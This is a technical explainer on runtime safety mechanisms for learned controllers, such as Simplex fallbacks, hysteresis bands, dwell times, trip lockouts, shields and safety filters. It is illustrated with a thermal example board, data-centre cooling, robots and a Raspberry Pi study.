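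### Handing back a data centre's cooling

Data centres already have conventional cooling controls, which are an obvious fallback after a trip. Google and DeepMind began in 2016 with a learned system that only recommended actions for human operators to carry out. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced a version that controlled the cooling directly. According to ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI*, a human could take over if an action seemed too risky.

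A later system from DeepMind and Google hands control back automatically. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports tests of it at two facilities with Trane Technologies, a provider of building management systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the learned controller chooses targets, such as a water temperature, and the building's existing controllers work to reach them. If the learned controller finds no action that it predicts to be safe, it returns control to the Sequence of Operations, the rules that ran the plant before.

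These rules have a record of running that building, so they are easier to trust than a new emergency controller. They also provide nearly normal service. The learned controller cut energy use by about 13% at a mixed-use building and 9% at a university chiller plant, and switching to the fallback mostly means losing those savings for a while. If the old rules ran the mixed-use building a tenth of the time, the overall saving would drop from 13% to about 12%.

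The trigger is less independent than the fallback because it relies on the learned controller's own predictions. The controller adds a pessimistic margin to these predictions, but it hands back control only when they leave it no safe action. If the model wrongly predicts that every action is safe, the trigger won't fire. A separate limit on measured temperatures would cover that case.

Learned controllers have since moved into working data centres. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 deployment of offline reinforcement learning, which trains on recorded data, with energy savings of 14 to 21%. However, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) says the use of deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres is at an early stage.

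Conventional cooling rules waste energy because their designers leave wide margins. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that these margins cause overcooling in mild weather and at part load. If a fallback has to err, it should err toward overcooling.

### Transferring control smoothly

A sound fallback can still cause trouble in its first few seconds. Many conventional controllers add a term proportional to the current error and an *integral* term, which accumulates past errors. The integral term can become badly out of date while the learned controller is in control.

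Suppose a learned controller holds a cooling valve 60% open when the room is 2 °C too warm. The conventional controller opens the valve by 5% for each degree of error and then adds its integral term. If that term is still at zero from the last restart, the valve drops to 10% open at the trip, and the room loses most of its cooling when it needs more. The integral term will eventually correct this, but the servers heat up in the meantime.

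The usual remedy is *bumpless transfer*. The conventional controller tracks the learned controller's command and sets its own integral term so that its output matches. Here it would set the term to 50%, so the valve stays at 60% at the switch and then opens further while the room remains too warm.

However, smoothness shouldn't delay an urgent response. If the room is close to its limit, the valve should open fully at once, and the conventional controller can then take over. An immediate jump to minimum power does no physical harm on the example board, so it needs no smoothing, but a sudden change in a car's steering could cause the accident that the trip was meant to prevent.

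### Checking the fallback's plan at run time

In the original Simplex architecture, engineers prove before deployment that the fallback works from every state in the recoverable set. Established methods exist for machines with simple linear behaviour, but Mehmood and colleagues note that there is no direct approach for nonlinear ones. Their alternative, Black-Box Simplex, checks one specific plan at a time while the machine runs, so the fallback itself can be unverified or even wrong.

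Each control step works like this:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback writes a plan that starts with this command and then tries to keep the machine safe.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. It accepts the plan only if the machine stays within its limits throughout, including when it repeats the last command forever.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the old plan stays in place.
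5. The machine carries out the next command in the stored plan.

The machine must start with a stored safe plan. Only another safe plan can replace it, so the machine always has one to follow. If the learned controller and the fallback both start producing plans that fail the safety check, the machine carries out the rest of the last plan that passed.

On the example board, a plan could be "use the proposed power for one second, then stay at 3 W". Suppose the learned controller proposes 20 W. At 66 °C, the simulation predicts that the board will reach 67.9 °C and then cool, so the plan passes. At 69 °C, the board would reach 70.8 °C, so the plan fails and the board goes to 3 W under the stored plan. (This ignores sensor error and switching delay.)

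This check relies more on the model than the fixed threshold does. The threshold needs only a maximum heating rate, but this check has to predict where each plan leads. For machines with uncertain behaviour, the decision module has to calculate every state the machine could reach, which can take a long time. The time limit in step 4 keeps a slow check from becoming dangerous, but a check that often runs out of time would keep interrupting the learned controller.

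Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated groups of F-16s whose neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Two aircraft collided when the networks controlled them directly. With Black-Box Simplex, 15 aircraft crossed a circle at the same time in a roundabout-like pattern, staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

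## When may the learned controller have control back?

The learned controller can have control back when the machine is far enough inside its limits that another trip won't follow immediately. A temperature reading is a good test of this, but a poor guide to whether the controller will repeat the mistake that caused the trip, so a design also needs a rule for a controller that keeps causing trips.

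### Why a single threshold causes rapid switching

Suppose the example board's monitor trips above 65 °C and returns control as soon as the temperature falls below 65 °C, while the learned controller always requests full power. Near the threshold, the board heats at 2 °C per second under the learned controller and cools at 1.4 °C per second under the fallback. If each change of power takes effect 0.3 seconds after the board crosses the threshold, the temperature swings between about 64.6 and 65.6 °C, and the monitor trips every 1.2 seconds. Engineers call this *chattering*. A faster monitor would trip even more often, because only the delay slows the switching. Sensor noise can also cause chattering, because when the board is at exactly 65 °C, the readings fall randomly above and below the threshold.

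A hysteresis band prevents this by making the board cool some way before control returns. With the board's time constant RC of 20 seconds, the times for cooling and heating are

t_cool = RC · ln[(T_trip − T_fallback) / (T_return − T_fallback)]

t_heat = RC · ln[(T_full − T_return) / (T_full − T_trip)]

T_return is the re-enable threshold. T_fallback and T_full are the temperatures where the board would settle under the fallback and at full power. In 25 °C air, these are 37 and 105 °C. With the 65/50 °C band, cooling from 65 to 50 °C takes 20 · ln(28/13), or 15.3 seconds, and heating back to 65 °C takes 20 · ln(55/40), or 6.4 seconds. The table compares this band with a narrower and a wider one, ignoring the switching delay and assuming all power is switching power.

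| Control returns at | Cooling | Heating | Trips per hour | Average speed | Average temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 3.9 s | 2.4 s | 572 | 71% | 62 °C |
| 50 °C | 15.3 s | 6.4 s | 166 | 67% | 57 °C |
| 40 °C | 44.7 s | 9.7 s | 66 | 62% | 49 °C |

A narrow band keeps the chip slightly faster, but it causes many more switches and makes the board hotter. In 40 °C air, the board settles at 52 °C under the fallback. If a wide band sets the re-enable point at 50 °C, the board never cools enough for the learned controller to get control back, even if a single bad reading caused the trip.

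The wait grows long before it becomes endless. Cooling to 50 °C takes 36 seconds in 35 °C air and 55 seconds in 37 °C air, and above 38 °C it never finishes. The re-enable threshold therefore has to satisfy

T_return > Tₐ + R · P_fallback

for the hottest air the machine will meet. A threshold of 60 °C would work on the example board in air up to 48 °C. This kind of lockout is safe, but it is easy to miss, because the machine keeps running and only seems slow. A monitor can report it by raising an alarm when a recovery takes much longer than the formula predicts.

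### When the re-enable rule affects safety

The re-enable rule matters less for safety than the trip threshold does. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that any re-enable rule is acceptable as long as it never returns control in a state where the monitor might have to trip immediately. On the example board, the temperature peaks at no more than 67.6 °C whether control returns at 60 °C or 40 °C.

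This holds for the temperature that the monitor measures, but parts of the machine that heat and cool slowly respond to its average. If the controller were stuck at full power, a battery next to the chip would drift towards 57 °C under the 65/50 band and towards 62 °C under the 65/60 band. If the battery's limit were 60 °C, the narrower band would let the battery exceed it while the board stayed within its own limit.

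A dwell time can also be dangerous if it delays the switch to the fallback. Suppose the example board had to stay in each mode for at least 20 seconds. After regaining control at 50 °C, the learned controller could run at full power for the whole 20 seconds, and the board would reach 85 °C before the monitor was allowed to trip. *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Hespanha and Morse, 1999) similarly warns that if a supervisor must leave every controller in place for a fixed time, a bad one can drive a nonlinear machine's state towards infinity before that time is up. A dwell time should therefore set a minimum stay in the fallback and never delay a trip.

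### A fanless Raspberry Pi 5

In *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS* (September 2026), Marasini and Zhou tested thresholds, dwell times and repeated readings on a real processor. Their scheduler is rule-based, and the only trained model in the experiment is the workload, a network that detects road damage in video. But the scheduler decides when a hot chip may speed up again, the same decision a monitor makes after a trip.

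They disconnected the fan of a Raspberry Pi 5 and left only the heat sink. At its full 2,400 MHz, the chip levelled off at 84.8 °C, and its hardware throttling cut in 1,823 times in 30 minutes. The scheduler tries to avoid this by moving between three frequency ceilings:

| Change of ceiling | Condition |
|---|---|
| 2,400 to 1,800 MHz | Above 75 °C |
| 1,800 to 1,500 MHz | Above 79 °C |
| 1,500 back to 1,800 MHz | Below 71 °C |
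| 1,800 back to 2,400 MHz | Below 68 °C |

Every change needs three readings in a row, taken half a second apart, and at least 20 seconds must have passed since the last change. The scheduler can also slow the chip early if the temperature is rising faster than 0.5 °C per second, but this trigger never fired in the 30-minute runs at normal room temperature.

Marasini and Zhou say they derived the thresholds from measured sensor noise instead of tuning them, but the noise only set a minimum width for the hysteresis bands. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.58 °C, and they required each band to be at least three times that, or 1.75 °C. This minimum is sensible because random errors will rarely carry a reading across the whole band, but the actual bands are much wider, at 7 and 8 °C. They set the upper thresholds by subtracting 9.9 and 2.3 °C from the temperatures at which the chip levelled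 off, and these margins look like ordinary engineering judgement.

The 20-second dwell time is twice a measured "thermal time constant" of 10 seconds, but that figure can't describe the whole board. With a time constant of 10 seconds, a board heading for 85 °C from room temperature would pass 75 °C in under 20 seconds. In the three runs with listed switching times, it took between 140 and 189 seconds to reach 75 °C. The dwell time is therefore short compared with the board's warm-up time, so the scheduler does little harm by applying it to slowing down as well as speeding up. The temperature went at most 1 °C above its target, and the chip's own throttling was a backstop.

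In a room at about 23 °C, the scheduler prevented all throttling and processed 11.82 frames per second. A baseline with the same temperature thresholds, but no dwell time or repeated readings, processed 11.07 frames per second and used slightly more energy per frame. A fixed ceiling of 1,800 MHz also avoided throttling and was faster than both, at 12.13 frames per second, but it had little margin and throttled heavily in a single run in 31 °C air. Switching between ceilings is worthwhile mainly if the surroundings change.

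### Why the baseline got stuck

The baseline was slower because it dropped to 1,500 MHz early in each run and stayed there until the end. At that speed the chip levelled off at about 73.9 °C, but the ceiling could rise only below 71 °C. The example board has the same problem in 40 °C air, whereas these runs took place in an ordinary room.

The scheduler with the guards had the same 71 °C threshold, but it returned to 1,800 MHz late in the run that Marasini and Zhou show in detail. They write that this happened as the chip cooled, but don't explain why it cooled below 71 °C when the baseline's chip never did. The guards can't be the direct reason, because they only delay changes, including a return to higher speed. A fall of about 3 °C in room temperature would have been enough, and Marasini and Zhou give the room temperature as 23 ± 2 °C, a range that allows a fall that large.

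The guards could still have helped by delaying the drop to 1,500 MHz, leaving more of the run at 1,800 MHz. Even this comparison is a little unclear, because the baseline's overshoot is listed as minus 3.0 °C, which seems to mean that it dropped to the lowest ceiling without ever reaching the 79 °C threshold for that drop.

Raising the re-enable threshold would be a more reliable fix than adding guards. A re-enable threshold of 75 °C would be above the temperature where the chip settles at 1,500 MHz and 4 °C below the 79 °C threshold. That 4 °C gap is more than twice the minimum that the sensor noise requires.

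### What the dwell time contributed

Marasini and Zhou also ran the scheduler three times without the dwell time. The average frame rate barely changed, but the standard deviation between runs rose sixfold, from 0.070 to 0.426 frames per second. One run stayed at 1,800 MHz to the end, while the others dropped to 1,500 MHz after 602 and 1,520 seconds. They conclude that the dwell time is necessary for reproducible behaviour.

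The switching times don't support this very well. In all three runs, every change came more than two minutes after the start or the previous change, so a 20-second dwell time would have allowed all of them. More likely, the chip's temperature levels off close to 79 °C at 1,800 MHz, so small differences determine whether and when it crosses the threshold. With three runs of each version, chance could explain much of the difference in spread.

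The scheduler can also let the chip overheat in warm air, and no re-enable rule can prevent this. In one exploratory run in 27 °C air, the chip reached about 89 °C and the hardware throttling took over. In another at 31 °C, the kernel forced the speed down. Marasini and Zhou attribute this to the same leakage that made their temperature prediction inaccurate, so the remedy is a stronger fallback or a fan.

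### Conditions for pendulums and robots

For a pendulum, the condition for returning control is closeness to upright rather than temperature. The monitor in Nesti and colleagues' pendulum system trips when the instability index reaches 1 and returns control to the learned controller when the index has fallen to 0.1. The index grows with the square of the distance from upright, so 0.1 corresponds to about 32% of the distance to the trip boundary. They chose the 0.1 threshold by experiment.

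Another option is a timer that keeps the fallback in control for a minimum time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, built a controller for pavement delivery robots in which a learned controller follows a path and a simple conventional one takes over if the robot may stray too far. To set the minimum time, they simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths. It took at most 12.45 seconds to settle from anywhere in the safe region, so the fallback keeps control for at least that long each time it takes over.

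Using this worst-case figure slowed the robot considerably on a simulated track with sharp corners. The fallback drives at no more than 0.5 metres per second, so each time the monitor trips, the robot drives slowly for about six metres. The learned controller alone averaged 0.730 metres per second but strayed up to 1.375 metres from the path, beyond its one-metre limit. Adding the monitor and fallback reduced the largest deviation to 0.708 metres, but it also reduced the average speed to 0.492 metres per second. The fallback alone averaged 0.490, so the robot lost almost all of the learned controller's speed advantage. On a gently curving track, the learned controller rarely needed help and its speed was unaffected.

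Jäger and colleagues suggest that an *average dwell time* could recover some of this loss. Hespanha and Morse define it by limiting the number of switches N between any two times t₀ and t:

N ≤ N₀ + (t − t₀)/τ

Hespanha and Morse proved that a system which switches between linear controllers remains stable if the average dwell time, τ, is long enough. Their condition allows at most N₀ + T/τ switches in any period of length T, where N₀ allows for short bursts. With τ = 60 seconds and N₀ = 4, the system could switch at most 14 times in any ten minutes, but several of those switches could come within a few seconds.

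Their proof requires the system to be stable under each controller separately. A learned controller may not meet this condition, and if it doesn't, longer waits between switches won't make the system stable. The limit on switching can stop two stabilizing controllers from destabilizing the machine by alternating too fast, but the monitor still has to detect a controller that is unstable on its own. Jäger and colleagues likewise warn that an average dwell time would need stricter monitoring.

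A newer robot controller, partly by the same researchers, does without a dwell time. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, from October 2026, control returns as soon as

V(x) ≤ α · c

V(x) is an energy-like measure of how far the robot is from following its path correctly, and c marks the edge of a region in which the fallback provably settles. The ratio α sets how far inside that edge the robot must be before the learned controller regains control. Simulations with α at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 showed no systematic difference. This is not very surprising, because trips happen at the edge of a larger region, so some hysteresis remains even when α is 1.

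In three outdoor runs with a learned controller, the longest takeover lasted 1.05 seconds, compared with a minimum of 12.45 seconds in the 2025 design. The robots and fallbacks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a worst-case timer can keep the fallback in control much longer than needed when most recoveries are quick.

The October 2026 paper argues that dwell times are unnecessary because the robot remains stable under any pattern of switching inside the region. That is true when every controller reduces V(x), but an unverified learned controller might not. The robot's protection after the handover comes from the monitor's check of each new command.

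### A cool chip does not mean a repaired controller

Under the fallback, the example board cools to 50 °C in 15.3 seconds whether the learned controller made one bad prediction or has been stuck at 20 W since its last software update. The controller has no influence on the board while it cools, so the temperature shows that the fallback works and that the board has recovered, but gives no information about the controller.

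With the 65/50 band, a controller stuck at full power would trip the monitor about 4,000 times a day. The board would stay below 70 °C, so an operator who checked only whether the temperature exceeded the limit would see nothing wrong.

The board's cooling rate can indicate a problem with the sensor or the heat sink. At 65 °C and minimum power in 25 °C air, the board can't cool faster than 1.4 °C per second. If the reading drops from 65 to 50 °C in one second, the sensor is probably faulty, and returning control would be a mistake because the monitor may not detect the next overheating. If the board cools much more slowly than expected, the air may be hot or the heat sink loose.

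To assess the controller, the monitor has to check what the controller would do. Neural Simplex, the design by Phan and colleagues, has a return rule that includes this check. While the fallback is still in control, the decision module simulates the machine under the learned controller for a set number of steps, and returns control only if the simulation contains no trip. On the example board, a ten-second simulation from 50 °C would show the temperature passing 65 °C after 6.4 seconds under a stuck controller, so that controller wouldn't get control back. A controller that had made a single mistake would probably regain control.

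This test needs a model of the machine, and it can miss a fault that appears only in conditions the simulation doesn't cover. Phan and colleagues also used a simpler rule, based on distance, for a simulated rover. The rover's fallback controller brakes and then turns away from obstacles. At top speed, the rover needs at least 0.41 metres of clear space to be in a recoverable state. The learned controller regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which guarantees no trip for the next four steps, or 0.4 seconds. This prevents chattering, but the clearance, like a cool chip, is evidence only about the machine's state.

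### Retraining before the return

Neural Simplex also tries to fix the learned controller while the fallback is in control. The learned controller runs in *shadow mode*, where it keeps proposing actions but the machine doesn't carry them out. The system simulates each proposed action for one step, penalizes it heavily if it would have caused a trip, and uses the result to retrain the network.

In the rover simulation, Phan and colleagues started 10,000 runs from random positions. The monitor tripped in 456 of them, and the fallback controlled the rover for 70,974 steps in total, with one retraining update at each step. They tested the learned controller alone, before and after retraining, from the same 1,000 starting positions. Runs with a trip fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million more samples of ordinary training helped less than these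 71,000 updates, probably because the updates came from situations in which the controller had gone wrong.

Phan and colleagues got a more dramatic result with a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. An overdose is hard to correct because the controller can't remove insulin, so the fallback turns the pump off. They deliberately undertrained the first controller, which reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, but in none after 61 updates.

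These results show that a controller can learn from its trips, but a retrained network is no more verified than the original. Eight of the rover's 1,000 runs still led to a trip. The method also needs a correct model of the machine to decide which actions to penalize. If the trip happened because the machine had changed, for example because the heat sink came loose, the simulation would train the controller for a board with the heat sink still attached. Retraining is also pointless if the fault lies in the software that feeds data to the network.

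### Counting trips and locking the controller out

A controller may stay broken, so a monitor needs a way to stop returning control to it. The original Simplex architecture had the strictest rule. According to Phan and colleagues, a controller that produced an unrecoverable action stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it.

A more forgiving option is a trip counter, which returns control automatically after the first few trips but locks the controller out if trips come too often. The average dwell time formula can set the limit if N counts trips instead of switches. Suppose the example board allows three trips plus one more for every ten minutes. A stuck controller exceeds this limit at its fourth trip, 79 seconds after a cold start, while a controller that trips once an hour because of bad readings is never locked out.

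The watchdog can also make the controller wait longer after each trip. If the wait starts at one minute and doubles with every trip, a stuck controller trips 11 times on the first day. The wait can go back to one minute after a long period without trips. This suits a device that nobody visits, since a temporary fault eventually clears without help.

The table shows what each rule would do on the example board in 25 °C air.

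| Rule after a trip | Trips in the first day if the controller is stuck at 20 W | Cost of one false trip |
|---|---|---|
| Return at 50 °C every time | About 4,000 | A few seconds at minimum power |
| Wait one minute, doubling with each trip | 11 | One minute at minimum power |
| Lock out after more than three trips plus one per ten minutes | 4 | A few seconds at minimum power |
| Latch the first trip | 1 | Minimum power until someone resets it |
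| Return with a 9 W cap | 1 | No more than 77% of top speed until the cap rises |

A trip counter has to allow for trips that aren't the controller's fault. On a hot day, a learned controller might trip several times before it adapts, and a lockout would remove it just when careful control is most useful. Recording the air temperature with each trip would help engineers tell these trips from ones caused by a faulty controller. The count also has to survive a restart. If it is only in working memory, a watchdog timer that reboots the board will erase it, and a broken controller's earlier trips will no longer count towards a lockout.

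### Latched trips and manual reset

Makers of heating appliances have long faced the same choice between automatic and manual reset. In the European standard for temperature controls, CENELEC's *EN IEC 60730-2-9:2019/A1:2019* (2019), a thermostat switches on and off to keep a temperature within a range, whereas a thermal cut-out acts only in abnormal conditions. Some cut-outs reset themselves, and others need a manual reset. Electropedia's *thermal cut-out* (1998), an entry in an international dictionary of electrical terms, adds that the user can't adjust the cut-out.

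If a learned controller normally runs close to the trip threshold and occasionally reaches it, the monitor is acting as a thermostat, and automatic return makes sense. If the controller should never get near the threshold, a trip means that something is wrong, and the monitor should behave like a manual-reset cut-out. On the example board, designers could use both, with automatic return after a trip at 65 °C and a latched trip at 67 °C. The second trip would mean that the first had failed to cool the board in time, or that a sensor was wrong.

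On the rover built by Nesti and colleagues, the monitor lifts its speed limits as soon as there is enough space, but a human operator has to acknowledge a safety stop before the learned controller can drive again.

A latched trip is a disadvantage when the controller could have recovered, as Shojaei found with the simulated spacecraft. It also needs someone there to reset it. A sensor on a remote mast might run at minimum speed for months because of one faulty reading.

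A manual reset does not guarantee that anyone has looked for the cause of the trip, as the Therac-25's one-key resume showed. A better procedure would require some evidence, such as the result of replaying the inputs from before the trip through the controller to see whether it repeats the mistake.

Restoring the software is a partial alternative. The hypervisor that Nesti and colleagues used can shut down a virtual machine that behaves abnormally and replace it with a trusted backup. That could remove an attacker's changes or repair corrupted files without a site visit. But if the mistake comes from the trained network, the backup will repeat it because it contains the same network.

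### Returning authority in stages

Control can return gradually. After a trip, a monitor can restrict what the learned controller may do, then relax the restriction as the controller behaves well, much as ZeroDVFS raises its speed caps in stages on a new board.

On the example board with a 9 W cap, the temperature would settle at 61 °C or lower in 25 °C air, so a controller stuck at its maximum could run indefinitely without a trip. The chip would run at 77% of its top speed, compared with 67% if the controller kept tripping and returning at full power. For a processor, a cap can therefore be better than repeated trips even if nobody repairs the controller.

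But with the cap at 10 W, the controller can't cause a trip, so the absence of trips doesn't show that it has learned to avoid them. To test it, the monitor has to raise the cap. At 12 W, a stuck controller would heat the board from 50 to 65 °C in 21 seconds. If a minute passes without a trip, the controller must have reduced the power by itself at some point, and the monitor can raise the cap again. The trip threshold stays in force throughout, so a failed test only leads to another cooling period.

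Designers can also blend the two controllers' commands. The October 2026 paper gives the usual formula:

u = (1 − σ) · u_learned + σ · u_fallback

After a trip, σ would start at 1 and fall gradually to 0 as the machine moves away from its limits. The command changes more smoothly than with a sudden switch, but the mixture is hard to verify because two sensible commands can cancel each other out. If a car's learned controller steers left around an obstacle and its fallback steers right, the average steers the car straight towards the obstacle. On the example board, an equal mix of 20 W and 3 W is 11.5 W, which is harmless as long as the monitor can still trip.

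## Can a guard correct single actions, and what does the controller learn from it?

A guard can correct single actions if it has a model of the machine that predicts where each one leads. It checks every command before the machine carries it out and changes only the unsafe ones. This preserves more of the learned controller's benefit than a trip, which takes control away for several seconds. If the controller is still learning, the guard's corrections also change the experience it learns from, and some controllers come to rely on the guard.

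### Shields

A *shield* is a guard that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute one automatically. Its running example is a 100-litre hot water tank. A learned controller opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

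The engineers supply the safety rules and a coarse model of the tank that contains little more than the flow limits. The model leaves out how much energy the heater uses, because the controller can learn that. An algorithm then treats the problem as a *safety game*. Each second, the environment picks any flow that the model permits and the controller picks a valve position. The controller loses if the tank ever breaks a safety rule. The game has 602 states, and a desktop computer built the shield in less than a second.

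Solving the game gives the set of states from which the controller can always win, however the water flows. The shield bans an action only if it could take the tank out of this set. For example, it blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until there are at least 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3.

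The winning set resembles the recoverable set in the Simplex architecture, but it includes every state from which some choice of actions keeps the system safe, not only those from which one particular fallback does. A shield can therefore intervene later than Simplex.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield checks the action the controller chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe, so it also works with a finished controller that was never designed for a shield. The controller can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

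In simulations, a shielded car learned to drive around a block without ever crashing, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded controllers for a water tank found the best policy sooner than unshielded ones. In a submarine video game, the shield enforced two rules about surfacing without affecting the score.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) still builds shields from the most permissive winning strategy of the game. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) adapts the method to environments whose inner workings are unknown.

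### A shield on the example board

Suppose the learned controller picks the example board's power once a second, and a shield has to keep the temperature at or below 65 °C. According to the board's equation, the temperature one second later is

T_next = 0.951 · T + 0.049 · (25 + 4P)

where 0.951 is e^(−1/20). The shield allows a power P if T_next is at most 65 °C. Full power passes this test up to about 62.9 °C. Above that, the highest safe power is

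P_max = 10 + 4.9 · (65 − T)

which is 14.9 W at 64 °C. The shield always allows 10 W below 65 °C, because at that power the board never gets hotter than 65 °C. Looking one second ahead is enough here, since the board has a safe action at every temperature up to the ceiling.

The table compares a trip with two versions of this shield when the controller is stuck at 20 W. It ignores sensor error and switching delay and assumes that all the power is switching power.

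| Guard | Average speed | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Trip at 65 °C, return at 50 °C | 67% | Swings between 50 and 65 °C |
| Shield that replaces unsafe requests with 3 W | About 71% | Stays between about 62 and 65 °C |
| Shield that replaces them with the highest safe power | 79% | Settles at 65 °C |

The shield interferes less because it does not wait for the board to cool to 50 °C. Most of the improvement comes from using the highest safe power as the replacement instead of the lowest power available. None of these guards would slow a controller that already keeps the board below the ceiling.

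In return, the shield needs a model of how each power setting changes the temperature, as does the plan check in Black-Box Simplex. On this board the calculation takes one line, but a shield's game can grow very quickly with the number of quantities it tracks. For example, six cores with 100 temperature levels each have a trillion combinations.

The shield also has to approve every decision, so if it hangs, either no new commands reach the processor or unchecked ones do. A limit monitor doesn't handle ordinary commands and only needs a reliable way to cut the power.

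### Why a limit monitor belongs behind the shield

Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that the main downside of their method is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. Their construction also counts the game as won if the machine does something the model rules out, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. They call the resulting states "paradise states". Every action is permitted there, so a shield built exactly this way stops protecting the machine once the machine's behavior has shown the model to be wrong.

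Suppose the example board's heat sink comes partly loose and its thermal resistance doubles to 8 °C/W. At 62.9 °C the shield allows full power and predicts 65 °C a second later, but the board reaches 65.9 °C. The model doesn't include this outcome, so the shield now permits full power at any temperature, and the board could pass 70 °C in less than two more seconds.

A limit monitor that trips at 67 °C would still work, because it doesn't use the model. With the usual 0.3-second delay and a sensor that reads 2 °C low, the board would peak just below 70 °C. The fallback could then cool it, since the board would settle at 49 °C at minimum power.

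Designers can also improve the shield by making it switch to minimum power when a prediction fails. But this fallback is more software to get right, and it might share a fault with the rest of the shield. A simple monitor behind the shield is an inexpensive backup. The monitor should never trip while the shield is working, so designers can latch its trips.

### Safety filters and control barrier functions

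When actions are continuous numbers, such as power or steering angle, designers often use a *safety filter*. At each step, it selects the safe action closest to the one the controller proposed. If the proposal is already safe, the filter doesn't change it. On the example board, the closest safe action is the smaller of the requested power and P_max. A drone has several motors and a complicated safe region, so its filter has to solve an optimisation problem.

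One way to define "safe" is with a *control barrier function* h, which is positive inside the limits and zero at the edge. The filter allows only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −k · h

This means the margin h can shrink only at a rate proportional to what is left of it, so at the edge it can't shrink at all.

For the example board, h can be 65 − T, the number of degrees left below the ceiling. The constant k determines how early the filter intervenes. With k = 1 per second, it starts limiting a full-power request at about 62.9 °C, almost the same as the one-second shield. With k = 0.2 per second, it starts at 51.7 °C and allows only 13.75 W at 60 °C. A small k makes the approach to the ceiling smoother and leaves more time to react, but it reduces performance while the board is still cool.

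Hobbs and colleagues list these smooth, minimal corrections among the reasons run-time safety mechanisms have become popular. The difficulty is finding h, which is obvious for the board but has to account for speed as well as position for a machine with momentum.

A *predictive* filter plans ahead, so its designer doesn't have to write down the safe region. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used one on a small drone in *Safety Filtering While Training*. At each step in simulation, the filter planned the next 20 steps (0.4 seconds) and checked that the drone could end in a region where a simple controller would keep it safe. This calculation made each training step about five times slower.

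### Blending two controllers

Blending the two controllers' commands can ease a learned controller back in after a trip, but it can also replace the trip. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that shifts weight from one controller to the other in steps, because sudden switches can cause harm. Its example is a pacemaker that jumps from 65 to 120 beats per minute and makes the patient dizzy.

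This approach was tested on a small remote-controlled car steered by both a neural network and a conventional lane-detection program. A reinforcement-learning algorithm set how much weight each one's steering command received. The car left the track 60% less often than under the neural network alone, and it drove faster.

However, they restrict the method to *soft* limits, which a machine may break with some penalty. A learned algorithm can set the weights wrongly, so the blend can't guarantee a hard limit. On the example board, a mix of a 20 W request and a 3 W fallback is safe only if the fallback's weight is at least 30% at 64 °C and at least 59% at 65 °C. To guarantee those weights, a designer would first need to calculate the highest safe power, and a safety filter could then apply that power directly.

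*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that researchers have worked mostly on designing safe fallbacks and relatively little on how the guard intervenes, so most filters still act either fully or not at all.

### Power budgets for each core

A processor can also cap power instead of predicting the effect of each action. In 25 °C air, a fixed 10 W cap would protect the example board without any temperature readings. But the cap has to be low enough for the hottest air the board will meet, and in 40 °C air that would be only 6.25 W. A fixed cap also rules out short bursts at 20 W, which a shield would allow on a cool board.

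*Thermal Safe Power* (TSP) is a budget of this kind for chips with many cores. It sets a power limit for each core that keeps the chip below its temperature limit. The power limit depends on how many cores are active. On the example board's chip, each core could use 2.5 W with four cores active, or 5 W with two. These figures don't account for hot spots, which would lower the limit when busy cores are next to each other.

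*RL-TIME* (Siyadatzadeh, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) built TSP into a learned controller that sets how many copies of each task run on different cores, so that another copy can finish if one fails. More copies make the system more reliable but also hotter, so the controller's reward increases with both reliability and compliance with TSP. The controller used 63% less power than earlier methods and kept within TSP 72% more often.

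That is a good result for a controller, but the reward only makes it less likely to exceed the budget. A guard would prevent this with a cap that the controller can't change. The reward and the cap work well together, because a controller that usually stays within the budget would rarely reach the cap.

### Which action to record

Many learned controllers continue training while a guard is active. They store each experience as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. After an override, the stored action could be either the one the controller proposed or the one the machine executed.

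Suppose the example board is at 64 °C. The controller proposes 20 W, the shield reduces this to 14.9 W, and a second later the board is at 65 °C. If the controller records the 20 W it proposed, it learns that proposing 20 W is harmless, which is true only while the shield is there. If it records the 14.9 W that was executed, it learns how the board responds to 14.9 W but not what happens when it proposes 20 W.

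Published advice conflicts on whether a controller should learn from the action it proposed or the one the machine executed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training the *critic*, the part of a controller that estimates how good an action is, on executed actions. Otherwise the critic would credit results to actions the machine never carried out. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write that *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from their current policy's choices, must store the proposed action, while *off-policy* algorithms, which can also learn from other policies' choices, can store either.

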